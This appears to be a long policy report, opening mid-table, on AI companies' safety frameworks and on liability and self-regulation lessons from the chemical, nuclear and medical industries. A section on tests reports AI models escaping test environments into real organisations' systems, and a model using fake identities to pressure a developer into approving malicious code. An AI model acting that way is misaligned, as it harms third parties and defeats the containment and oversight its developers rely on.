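| Anthropic: outperform its reward programme | Research staff | Completed early | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: assess automated research and report on it | Staff time and some secrecy | Reported, but understated in August | METR, with heavy redactions |

The OpenAI entry covers the company's announced pause in internal work on Astra, which is not the same as halting a training run.

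Cost alone doesn't explain which promises the companies kept. Eight companies didn't keep the cheap one, while Anthropic and OpenAI adopted some expensive safeguards. Those two receive the most scrutiny and had released statements that journalists and former staff could quote against them. Their staff may also care more about the risks. The table isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and it has almost no information about companies such as Magic or G42, whose conduct few outsiders have examined.

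### Tests that reached real systems

Checking whether companies kept their promises also misses dangers that no company promised to prevent. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta entered real organisations' computer systems during tests, as an OpenAI model had done at Hugging Face. In Anthropic's cases, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet.

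Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute investigated and found no evidence of real-world harm.

A company could follow a typical framework and still have an accident like these, because the nine common elements that METR looks for in frameworks do not include isolating tests from real systems. Full elicitation, which seven of the frameworks address, makes isolation more important, because a model with extra tools can do more damage if it reaches real systems.

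### Why one mistake can happen everywhere

When companies share a practice, they also share its weaknesses. Suppose three companies test similar models for a new and dangerous ability, and any one test has a 10% chance of missing it. If the companies use unrelated tests, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If they all use the same test, a blind spot in it makes all three miss the ability, so the chance is one in ten.

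| | Three unrelated tests | One shared test | Shared test plus each company's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three miss the danger | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| At least one misses it | 27.1% | 10% | 2.7% |
| Average number that miss it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Although the shared test is worse in some ways, it makes it less likely that at least one company misses the danger, because the companies succeed or fail together. If a single unsafe model is enough to cause a disaster, three companies that share a test are safer than three that use unrelated tests of the same quality.

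Variety in testing is more valuable when one company's discovery would alert the others. A company that discovers its model can build a new kind of cyberattack can warn rivals whose models are about to reach the same level. Nobody can give that warning if every company's tests miss the danger. In the example, it is best for each company to run the common test and a different one of its own. This costs more, and a company that only wants to match its peers has no reason to pay for the second test.

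The incidents of 2026 look like this kind of failure, since models at several companies got out of tests within months of one another. The companies might have used the same contractor or software, or their testers might all have assumed that a simulated target would stay simulated. But separate teams can also make the same ordinary mistake, and people misconfigured networks long before AI. It is also possible that careless containment was harmless at every company for years, until their models, which are close in capability, became able to exploit it at about the same time.

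To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know who built each test environment, how the model reached the internet, and who was supposed to check. METR has investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident, and comparable investigations at the other companies could show whether the same fault recurred. The resemblance between the incidents suggests that companies could fail in the same way, but it doesn't establish that these incidents had a common source.

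### Harm that did not happen

Even a complete record of kept promises would not show how much harm the companies had prevented. Anthropic can count the requests its filters block, but most of those requests may come from students, novelists or people testing the filters. If one came from a would-be attacker, nobody would know whether the attack would have succeeded had the request been answered.

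Waiting to see whether disasters happen is also a poor test. Suppose a safeguard is meant to halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 97.0% if the safeguard does nothing and 98.5% if it works. These chances are so close that three such years would be hardly any evidence that the safeguard works, even though halving the risk would be a major achievement.

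Most of the evidence about what companies did also comes from the companies. They choose which lapses to disclose, which data evaluators see and, in METR's case, which findings the public can read. Several of the criticisms of Anthropic cited here rely on documents that Anthropic published or access that it granted. Companies that publish less give critics less evidence, so their cleaner records should not count in their favour.

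## What shared safety practices achieved in chemicals, nuclear power and medicine

Shared safety practices have a mixed record in older industries, which have counted their pollution, accidents and deaths for decades. Chemical companies that joined a shared programme cut pollution no faster than other companies, although they may have had fewer accidents. American nuclear plants became safer after their owners began to inspect one another, but nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the inspections. When American states changed the legal standard for doctors, medical practice became more uniform and patients' health stayed about the same.

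### A chemical industry code without penalties

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could not repair its reputation alone. In 1989 the industry's main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all members to take part.

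Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes didn't specify what results companies had to achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade. AI companies have similar freedom under frontier safety frameworks.

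King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. American law requires such plants to report how much of each toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

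Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. The difference in yearly improvement was small, about a ninth of the usual spread (the standard deviation) among firms. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That method relies on the few firms that joined or left, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not help members cut pollution faster.

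The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about two among members. Without this comparison, the industry's overall improvement could have been credited to Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies outside it.

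A later study covered more years and better accounted for existing differences between members and non-members. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to an equivalent non-member. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would offset more than three years of that decline.

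To separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins, the study used reasons for joining that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but a Dow plant in Louisiana has no direct reason to change how much it pollutes. The method fails if Dow's engineers use what they learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant too.

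The published estimate is a 15.1% increase in pollution per unit of activity, but the size of the effect is less certain than that figure suggests. An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and put the effect on pollution per employee between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase. Neither version is consistent with a large reduction.

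### Why members might pollute more

Programmes like Responsible Care can attract the companies that most need protection, a problem called adverse selection. Companies that pollute more face more lawsuits, protests and inspections, so they have more to gain from the respectability that membership brings. King and Lenox describe membership as a form of insurance. A member accused of damaging the environment could argue that it wasn't negligent because it had followed commonly accepted practice. AI companies might hope to get the same protection from liability from their safety frameworks.

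Membership can also weaken a company's reasons to improve, a problem economists call moral hazard. If a company's emissions cost it $4 million a year in lawsuits and lost contracts, it would gain by spending $3 million a year to clean up and end those losses. But if joining a respected programme halved the losses, cleaning up would still cost $3 million and save only $2 million, so the company would leave its emissions as they are. A credible threat of expulsion would restore the incentive, but only if somebody checked the company's emissions.

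The studies disagree about which problem was more important. In the earlier draft, members' plants polluted about 20% more per employee in a simple comparison, but only 3–5% more after correcting for the kind of company that joined, which points to adverse selection. The larger published estimate already includes a similar correction, so it points to moral hazard. Although members were dirtier at the start, most early members can't have joined the trade association for the programme's protection, because they belonged to it before Responsible Care existed. King and Lenox also found no sign of dirty companies rushing to join later.

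The programme does seem to have protected the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) examined how much an accident at one chemical company harmed the others. This harm increased after a major crisis in the industry and decreased once the companies set up the programme. Barnett and King also note that studies of self-regulation generally find that it benefits firms but don't find that it limits their harmful practices. Together with the pollution studies, these findings are the clearest evidence from the three industries that a shared practice can reduce blame without reducing harm.

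### Fewer accidents, with the same codes

Responsible Care also covered accidents, and its results there look better than its results on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, 1988 to 2001. They estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants owned by members, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

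The smaller figure, from the matching estimate, is easier to believe because members had larger and dirtier plants. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation of the research, reports that members had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants and non-members had 1.12. If the programme prevented another 2.99, members would have had about four times the non-members' rate without it. The matching estimate implies that they would have had about twice the non-members' rate.

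The evidence is also thin. The study covers only 304 accidents, each of which killed at least one person or put three in hospital. The larger estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers normally use, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents alone.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a good explanation for why the same programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and workers want to avoid injury, so safety can improve quickly once senior managers pay attention to it. Chief executives had to sign reports on safety and face their peers at regional meetings, which may have been enough to get their attention. But cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and a company may gain nothing from it if the law doesn't restrict the chemical.

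If this is right, self-regulation works best against harms that already cost the company money. AI companies would then have good reason to stop their models from damaging the companies' own systems, but less reason to spend money on dangers that mainly affect people outside the company.

### What auditors added

In 2005, the chemical industry tried to fix the programme's most obvious weakness by starting to require members to get certification from an independent auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found the same for accidents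 at 1,136 plants over the same period.

The two studies give little support to the idea that adding auditors is enough, though an insignificant result doesn't prove that certification did nothing, especially for accidents, which are rare. The original codes let each company choose its own targets, so an auditor checking compliance could pass a company that had chosen easy ones. The audits planned in Illinois have the same weakness.

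### Nuclear inspections with consequences

In March 1979, part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. By December, the electricity companies that owned America's nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to promote high safety standards. They had realised that the public would blame all of them for an accident at any one plant. Barnett and King quote INPO's founding chairman as saying that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

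*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the report of the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked at the time. INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more on the report. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and how the plant corrected its mistakes. INPO discouraged checklists because it didn't want plants to aim just to tick boxes.

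INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others immediately. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the top plants by name and said nothing about the rest.

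Keeping the grades confidential lets plant staff admit problems to inspectors without the press reporting them, and lets inspectors be blunt. INPO still shares the lessons with other plants, without naming the site. But people who live near a badly run plant never learn its grade.

The grades also affect insurance premiums. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants, can see INPO's ratings and charges less for sites with better ones. It also requires the companies it insures to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight. No company had ever left INPO.

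A federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backs INPO's work. INPO meets with it four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. That backing mattered at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected again, but was not satisfied with the response. The regulator eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a plan to restart it, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

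Peach Bottom established INPO's reputation within the industry, but it is also evidence of the limits of peer pressure. INPO had found the danger and had long urged the company to act, but the plant closed only when an agency with legal power ordered it to.

### How much INPO lowered the risk

INPO probably made nuclear plants safer, but the evidence is much weaker than INPO's reputation suggests. The best-known account, *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), calls the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. Rees conducted well over 100 interviews, which are a good way to learn how the inspections worked and why managers took them seriously. They are less useful for measuring how much the risk fell, because the people who had built or run the system had reasons to think well of it.

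The nuclear industry's safety figures also improved. The presidential commission reports that over three decades the industry greatly reduced its automatic emergency shutdowns and cut its rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of the 1980s level. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every American company with nuclear plants belonged to it, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The regulator also changed its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience, both of which may have helped. The chemical industry's emissions fell substantially too, and researchers could tell that Responsible Care's members deserved little credit only because they could compare them with non-members.

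The absence of another meltdown in the United States is even weaker evidence that INPO made reactors safer. About 104 reactors running for 30 years make roughly 3,000 reactor-years. If each reactor had a one-in-10,000 chance of a meltdown each year, the industry would have had a 73% chance of avoiding one over those three decades even if INPO had achieved nothing.

The best reason to credit INPO with the improvement is that its methods could plausibly have produced it. Inspectors with recent experience of running a plant looked for specific faults. Companies that didn't fix them faced financial costs and embarrassment, and sometimes people lost their jobs. Responsible Care had no comparable inspections or penalties in its early years.

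### Doctors who practise with lawsuits in mind

Medicine provides better evidence on how the law changes behaviour, partly because courts usually judge doctors by their profession's own customs. Defensive medicine is care that a doctor gives or avoids mainly to reduce the risk of being sued.

Most doctors in high-risk specialties say they practise defensive medicine. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2005), in *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*, surveyed surgeons, obstetricians, radiologists and other specialists in Pennsylvania in 2003. Of the 824 who replied, 93% reported practising defensively. When asked about their most recent defensive act, 43% of these doctors described using clinically unnecessary imaging. Of all respondents, 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures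 or avoiding patients with complicated problems.

These figures show how common the motive is, but not how much care it changes. Pennsylvania was in a malpractice insurance crisis, and doctors who wanted the law reformed had a reason to emphasise its effects. There was also no comparison group of doctors who faced less legal risk.

*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) compared elderly patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990, in states that had limited malpractice liability and states that had not. Reforms that directly reduced liability, such as caps on damages, lowered hospital spending by 5–9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications. At least some of the care doctors had been giving therefore protected them more than their patients.

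The result for heart disease may not apply to medicine as a whole. In *Limiting Tort Liability for Medical Malpractice* (2004), the Congressional Budget Office applied similar methods to a broader set of illnesses and found no evidence that limits on liability reduced spending. Heart disease may be unusual because doctors can choose among many expensive tests and treatments for it.

### What happened when the legal standard changed

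Michael Frakes's *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013) bears most directly on whether law causes conformity. American states used to judge doctors against others in the same area, but many later switched to a national standard. Frakes used hospital records from the late 1970s to 2005 to compare states that switched with states that didn't.

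After a state adopted the national standard, the gap between its use of various treatments and the national average shrank by 30–50%. For example, if surgeons delivered 20% of babies by caesarean section nationally and 14% in one state, adopting the standard would narrow the six-point gap by about two or three points, taking the state to 16 or 17%. A state that started at 26% would come down by the same amount.

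The change in law made doctors' practices more alike, but Frakes found no associated change in patients' health. The study's main weakness is that states did not change their laws at random. A state whose doctors already looked to national journals and training might have been more likely to change its law, although Frakes's comparison of trends over time reduces that worry. The health measures in hospital records could also miss smaller benefits.

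In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found evidence that care improved when a new legal standard expected more of doctors than the old one had. They found no evidence that care got worse when the new standard expected less, or when states capped damages. Their measures of quality included avoidable hospital admissions and deaths from selected conditions. Doctors may keep following what they know is good practice after the legal pressure eases because they deal with patients directly and have a professional reputation to protect.

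These studies suggest that a legal standard based on what peers do would make AI companies' safety practices more uniform, and that the benefit would depend on how good the common practice was. A company with weak safeguards might improve them, but one with unusually strong safeguards might relax them towards the average.

Defensive medicine may also be a misleading guide to how AI companies will respond to the fear of lawsuits. A doctor who orders an unnecessary scan usually bills the patient's insurer, so caution costs the doctor very little. An AI company pays for its own tests and loses sales if they delay a launch. Fear of lawsuits leads doctors to test too much, but it could lead an AI company to test only as much as its competitors do.

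### Which of these conditions AI companies meet

The industries differed in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Medicine | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for poor practice | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Peer pressure, higher premiums, closure by the regulator | Lawsuits, loss of licence | Small fines in American states, possible recall in the EU, lawsuits |
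| Outside inspection | None at first, certification from 2005 | Every two years by INPO, and by the regulator | Often only after a patient complains | Occasional and by invitation, with audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Harm that outsiders can count | Toxic releases and accidents | Emergency shutdowns, radiation exposure | Deaths and complications | A few incidents, mostly disclosed by the companies |
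| Exposure to one member's accident | High after Bhopal | Very high | Low | Probably high after a disaster |

Nuclear power had the strongest arrangements in most of these respects, so its experience can't show which mattered most. The chemical industry's experience with certification suggests that outside inspection does little by itself. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who co-wrote two of the chemical studies, argues that effective programmes need a combination of outside pressure to discipline members, clear and impartial evaluation (often by third parties), and a way to revise the rules.

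AI companies share one of INPO's main advantages: there are few of them. The leading AI companies are fewer than the 26 electricity companies, which should make them easier to bring together. They also have a common interest in safety, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model could lead governments to restrict them all. After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear industry stopped expanding for more than three decades. But it took that accident to make the electricity companies act on their common interest, and AI companies have not had one on that scale.

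Competition is a much bigger obstacle for AI companies than it was for INPO's members. King and Lenox note that regulation limited economic competition among nuclear companies. A company could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant without losing customers to it. If OpenAI's engineers spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic, they would learn secrets worth billions of dollars. The Oil & Gas Journal raised similar objections to an INPO for oil companies, which worry about antitrust law and about exposing proprietary information. It added that drilling technology varies and that there can be more than one right way to complete a well. There can also be more than one right way to train a model.

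Independent evaluators such as METR avoid some of these problems because they don't sell rival models. But METR needs a company's permission to come back, whereas INPO's inspectors visited on a regular schedule. A company that turned them away would have had to explain why to its insurer.

No regulator backs AI evaluators the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed INPO. A large developer could easily afford the fines under the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The European Commission's power to recall a model comes closer to the power the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used to close Peach Bottom, but no evaluator has INPO's routine of meeting the regulator four times a year and reporting plants that won't improve.

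The oil industry is a warning about letting a trade body write safety standards. The American Petroleum Institute wrote them for offshore drilling while also lobbying for the industry. One industry representative told the presidential commission that the institute's proposals increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a standard that almost any company could meet. The government adopted many of the institute's standards as official rules. From 2004 to 2009, workers on offshore rigs died at more than four times the rate in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Working conditions differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that weak standards caused the deaths, but the gap is hard to explain by the nature of the work alone.

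### Too few catastrophes to count

The comparison with older industries is weakest for the disasters AI frameworks are mainly meant to prevent. Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care because thousands of plants reported their emissions every year. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran could not detect an effect on fatal accidents, even with almost 24,000 plant-years of data. The twelve AI companies with published frameworks would need nearly 2,000 years to produce as many company-years of data.

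Nuclear engineers track the risk of a meltdown by counting smaller events that could lead to one. An emergency shutdown is useful to count because engineers understand the chain of failures that connects it to a damaged core. AI companies could count how often a model gets out of a test environment or testers defeat a safety filter. These events are worth recording, but nobody yet knows how strongly they predict a catastrophe. Halving the number of filter failures might halve the risk of a biological attack, or it might make almost no difference because a determined attacker needs only one failure.

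Counting near misses also makes it tempting to treat progress on one kind of risk as progress on safety overall. Chemical companies seem to have made more progress on accidents, which were expensive and embarrassing for them, than on pollution, which mostly harmed other people. Similarly, an AI company that reports fewer and fewer escapes from its test environments may well be getting safer in that respect while the danger from people who misuse its models stays the same.

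## Rules that would tie legal protection to lower risk

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Its appeal is that a company then gains little from matching its peers, but it works poorly for the worst disasters because no company could pay for them. The main alternatives are safe harbours, outside checks, licences for engineers and limits that all companies share. Each depends on somebody writing a good standard, and AI companies know the most about what it should contain.

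### Paying for harm regardless of care

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, illustrates strict liability with a tiger, whose owner is responsible for anyone it hurts. The owner is liable even if other owners' cages were just as weak. If an AI safeguard costs $5 million and prevents $8 million of expected harm, a strictly liable company should buy it even if no rival has it, because it would otherwise pay for the harm.

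The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures. It would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, a legal category that includes blasting with dynamite. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, which the bill defines as at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could recover the full amount from any frontier developer that contributed to the model. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt, and developers could not shift the cost to them by contract.

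Courts could also apply strict liability without a new law. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that AI probably fits an English rule from 1868 about keeping something "likely to do mischief if it escapes". The rule seems well suited to a model that breaks out of its test environment, but American courts usually apply it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. According to Ramakrishnan, an influential summary of the law also excludes any activity in "common usage". If enough developers build models with the same dangerous ability, a court might decide that building them is common, and matching peers would then protect a company. Desai thinks lawyers could still make a strong case over rogue models that most people can't use. A statute like the model bill would settle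 whether strict liability applies.

### When the company can't pay or the victim can't prove it

Strict liability deters companies much less when the harm is larger than everything the company owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would do $1 trillion of damage with the first release and $5 trillion with the second, but the second would be more profitable. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the less harmful release.

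Negligence gives it a reason if the safer choice might persuade a jury that it was careful. For a developer worth $900 billion, an extra 30% chance of winning in court would be worth

1% × 30% × $900 billion = $2.7 billion.

But if juries mainly reward companies for resembling their competitors, the same $2.7 billion becomes a reward for matching peers.

Legislators could require developers to hold insurance or enough assets to pay damages. The model bill requires neither, so for property damage, its incentives are strongest when losses fall between $1 billion and the most the developer can pay. Insurance would work best if insurers could tell careful companies from careless ones. The nuclear industry's insurer does this with the help of inspection grades, but nobody has comparable grades for AI companies.

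Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, would let courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that suggest a risk of an uninsurable disaster. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $100 million, and a 5% chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind. Punitive damages of $2 billion after the smaller accident would give the company an expected cost of $100 million too (5% × $2 billion), and a large company could afford the $2 billion. But the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

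Doubts about causation also weaken strict liability. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that a missing test would have prevented their injury, but they must still prove which model caused it. If they can do so in only 40% of cases, the $5 million safeguard saves the company $3.2 million, and a company that cares only about money won't buy it. The model bill would make developers that publish a model's weights liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, but victims would still have to trace the catastrophe to that model.

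### The argument over strict liability

Ramakrishnan's main objection to a general rule of strict liability is that AI models benefit many people who never pay the developer. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that one student learns to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. The developer would pay for the theft but receive nothing for the good that other students do. It might then make the model refuse useful requests, such as questions about safe doses of medicine. Ramakrishnan cites vaccines as an example, since liability has probably driven some of them off the market.

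The objection is weaker against a rule that covers only catastrophes. It still partly applies in cybersecurity, where a model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and the people who fix the flaws. Kahn's article also warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for its customers' accidents may prefer to do the customers' work itself.

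Weil argues that negligence law misses an important choice, which is whether to release a system at all. A court normally asks which precaution the developer left out, but there may be none if nobody knows how to prevent a dangerous behaviour. Ramakrishnan replies that a jury can find the release itself careless. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

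Ramakrishnan suggests a compromise for cases where a model clearly malfunctions or does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The jury could infer carelessness from the behaviour alone, or the judge could require the company to prove that it had been careful. Following common practice would still help the company, but the victim would no longer need to uncover the company's internal decisions before reaching a jury.

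The case for strict liability is strongest for accidents that the developer can afford to pay for, such as a model escaping from a test and shutting down a hospital's computers. Nobody benefits from the escape, and the developer may well be able to identify the model from its logs. The case is weaker when someone misuses a generally useful ability, especially with a model that anyone could download.

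### What legislators were considering in autumn 2026

The main bill in the US Senate would set a less demanding standard than negligence. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced it on about 1 October. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious danger, so a company that took the same precautions as its peers would have a good defence. The bill could still be useful because it would clarify that criminal hacking laws apply to companies and users whose AI agents break into computers. At a hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability.

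U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, preferred to rely on existing liability law, but legal experts warned that it might be too weak (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). European lawmakers were divided over whether to bring back AI liability rules. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said a Green member of the European Parliament (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

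### Protection for companies that meet a standard

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets stated conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes one for AI developers. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could opt in, and those that did would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models.

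Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and wants several private bodies so that different approaches can compete. These bodies would examine the whole company, because individual models change too often to be a good basis for regulation. A company would gain from matching its peers only if its certifier accepted common practice as good enough. It would then gain more than it does now, because following common practice would give it immunity from these claims instead of just evidence to show a jury.

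Competition could also lead developers to choose the easiest certifier. Suppose a developer expects its customers to do $30 million of harm a year, all of which it would have to pay for without a certificate. It can choose between a strict certifier and a lax one (figures in millions of dollars):

| | No certificate | Strict certifier | Lax certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of required safeguards | 0 | 12 | 2 |
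| Expected harm | 30 | 10 | 28 |
| Developer pays | 30 | 12 | 2 |
| Victims bear | 0 | 10 | 28 |

The developer saves most with the lax certifier, which leaves victims to bear almost all of the harm. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. One possible remedy would be to make certifiers pay a share of the harm, s, and recover the cost through their fees. The strict certifier would then be cheaper when

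2 + 28s > 12 + 10s, which means s > 0.56.

So certifiers would have to pay for more than half of the harm before this developer preferred the strict one.

The protection would also cover misuse that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent, such as a biological attack. Victims could still sue the attacker, but few attackers could pay the damages.

Ohio has had a narrower safe harbour since 2018. Under its Data Protection Act, a business that suffers a data breach can defend itself against claims of inadequate security by showing that it followed a written programme that reasonably conforms to a standard listed in the law, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. Matching other businesses' practices isn't enough unless those practices also conform to a listed standard. This approach suits data security because specialists have long experience of breaches. NIST's guidance on AI leaves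 much more to each company's judgement, so a similar law that listed it could protect a developer with weak safeguards.

Some safe harbours reward disclosure. The RISE Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, would protect developers from claims over certain errors when professionals such as doctors use their AI products. The protection would not cover fraud or knowing misrepresentation, according to the text on congress.wiki. To qualify, a developer would mainly have to publish technical documents about its model. The documents could help a doctor decide whether to trust the product, but a developer could accurately describe a weak safeguard and keep its immunity.

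OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law opposed "blanket safe harbors". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, says this states a position without setting a standard, because OpenAI did not say whether complying with the law would give a company immunity or only count as evidence of care. If compliance gave immunity, a company whose framework resembled its peers' might never have to defend it before a jury.

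### Who pays the checker and who writes the test

Outside checks are more reliable when the company doesn't choose or pay the checker. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut emissions.

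AI companies are still following the older model. According to Roll Call, their executives signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 that set out "layers of controls and audits", and President Trump called it "morally binding". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

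Internal controls are procedures, such as rules on who must approve a release, so an audit of them may miss a weak safety test, as the Illinois audits could. The accord could also strengthen a company's defence in court, because each company could point out that the other leading developers had accepted the same controls. On 9 October, the government's AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and fix the harm or face unspecified consequences, Eastland reports.

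Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that most American stockbroking firms must join and that can fine or expel them. An AI body without such powers could end up like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which expelled nobody in its first decade. The body's tests could still do more than an audit of procedures if they measured what a model can do and how well its safeguards resist attack.

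Elon Musk suggested that AI companies test one another's models. Rivals have the necessary skills and a commercial reason to find faults, but they might also go easy on one another in return for the same treatment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs measurement standards and a duty to fix what testers find. She warned that testing could become a "checkbox exercise" without clear responsibilities.

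Under OpenAI's June proposal, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test the most capable models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests extending the deadline instead. Anthropic proposed a stronger version, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

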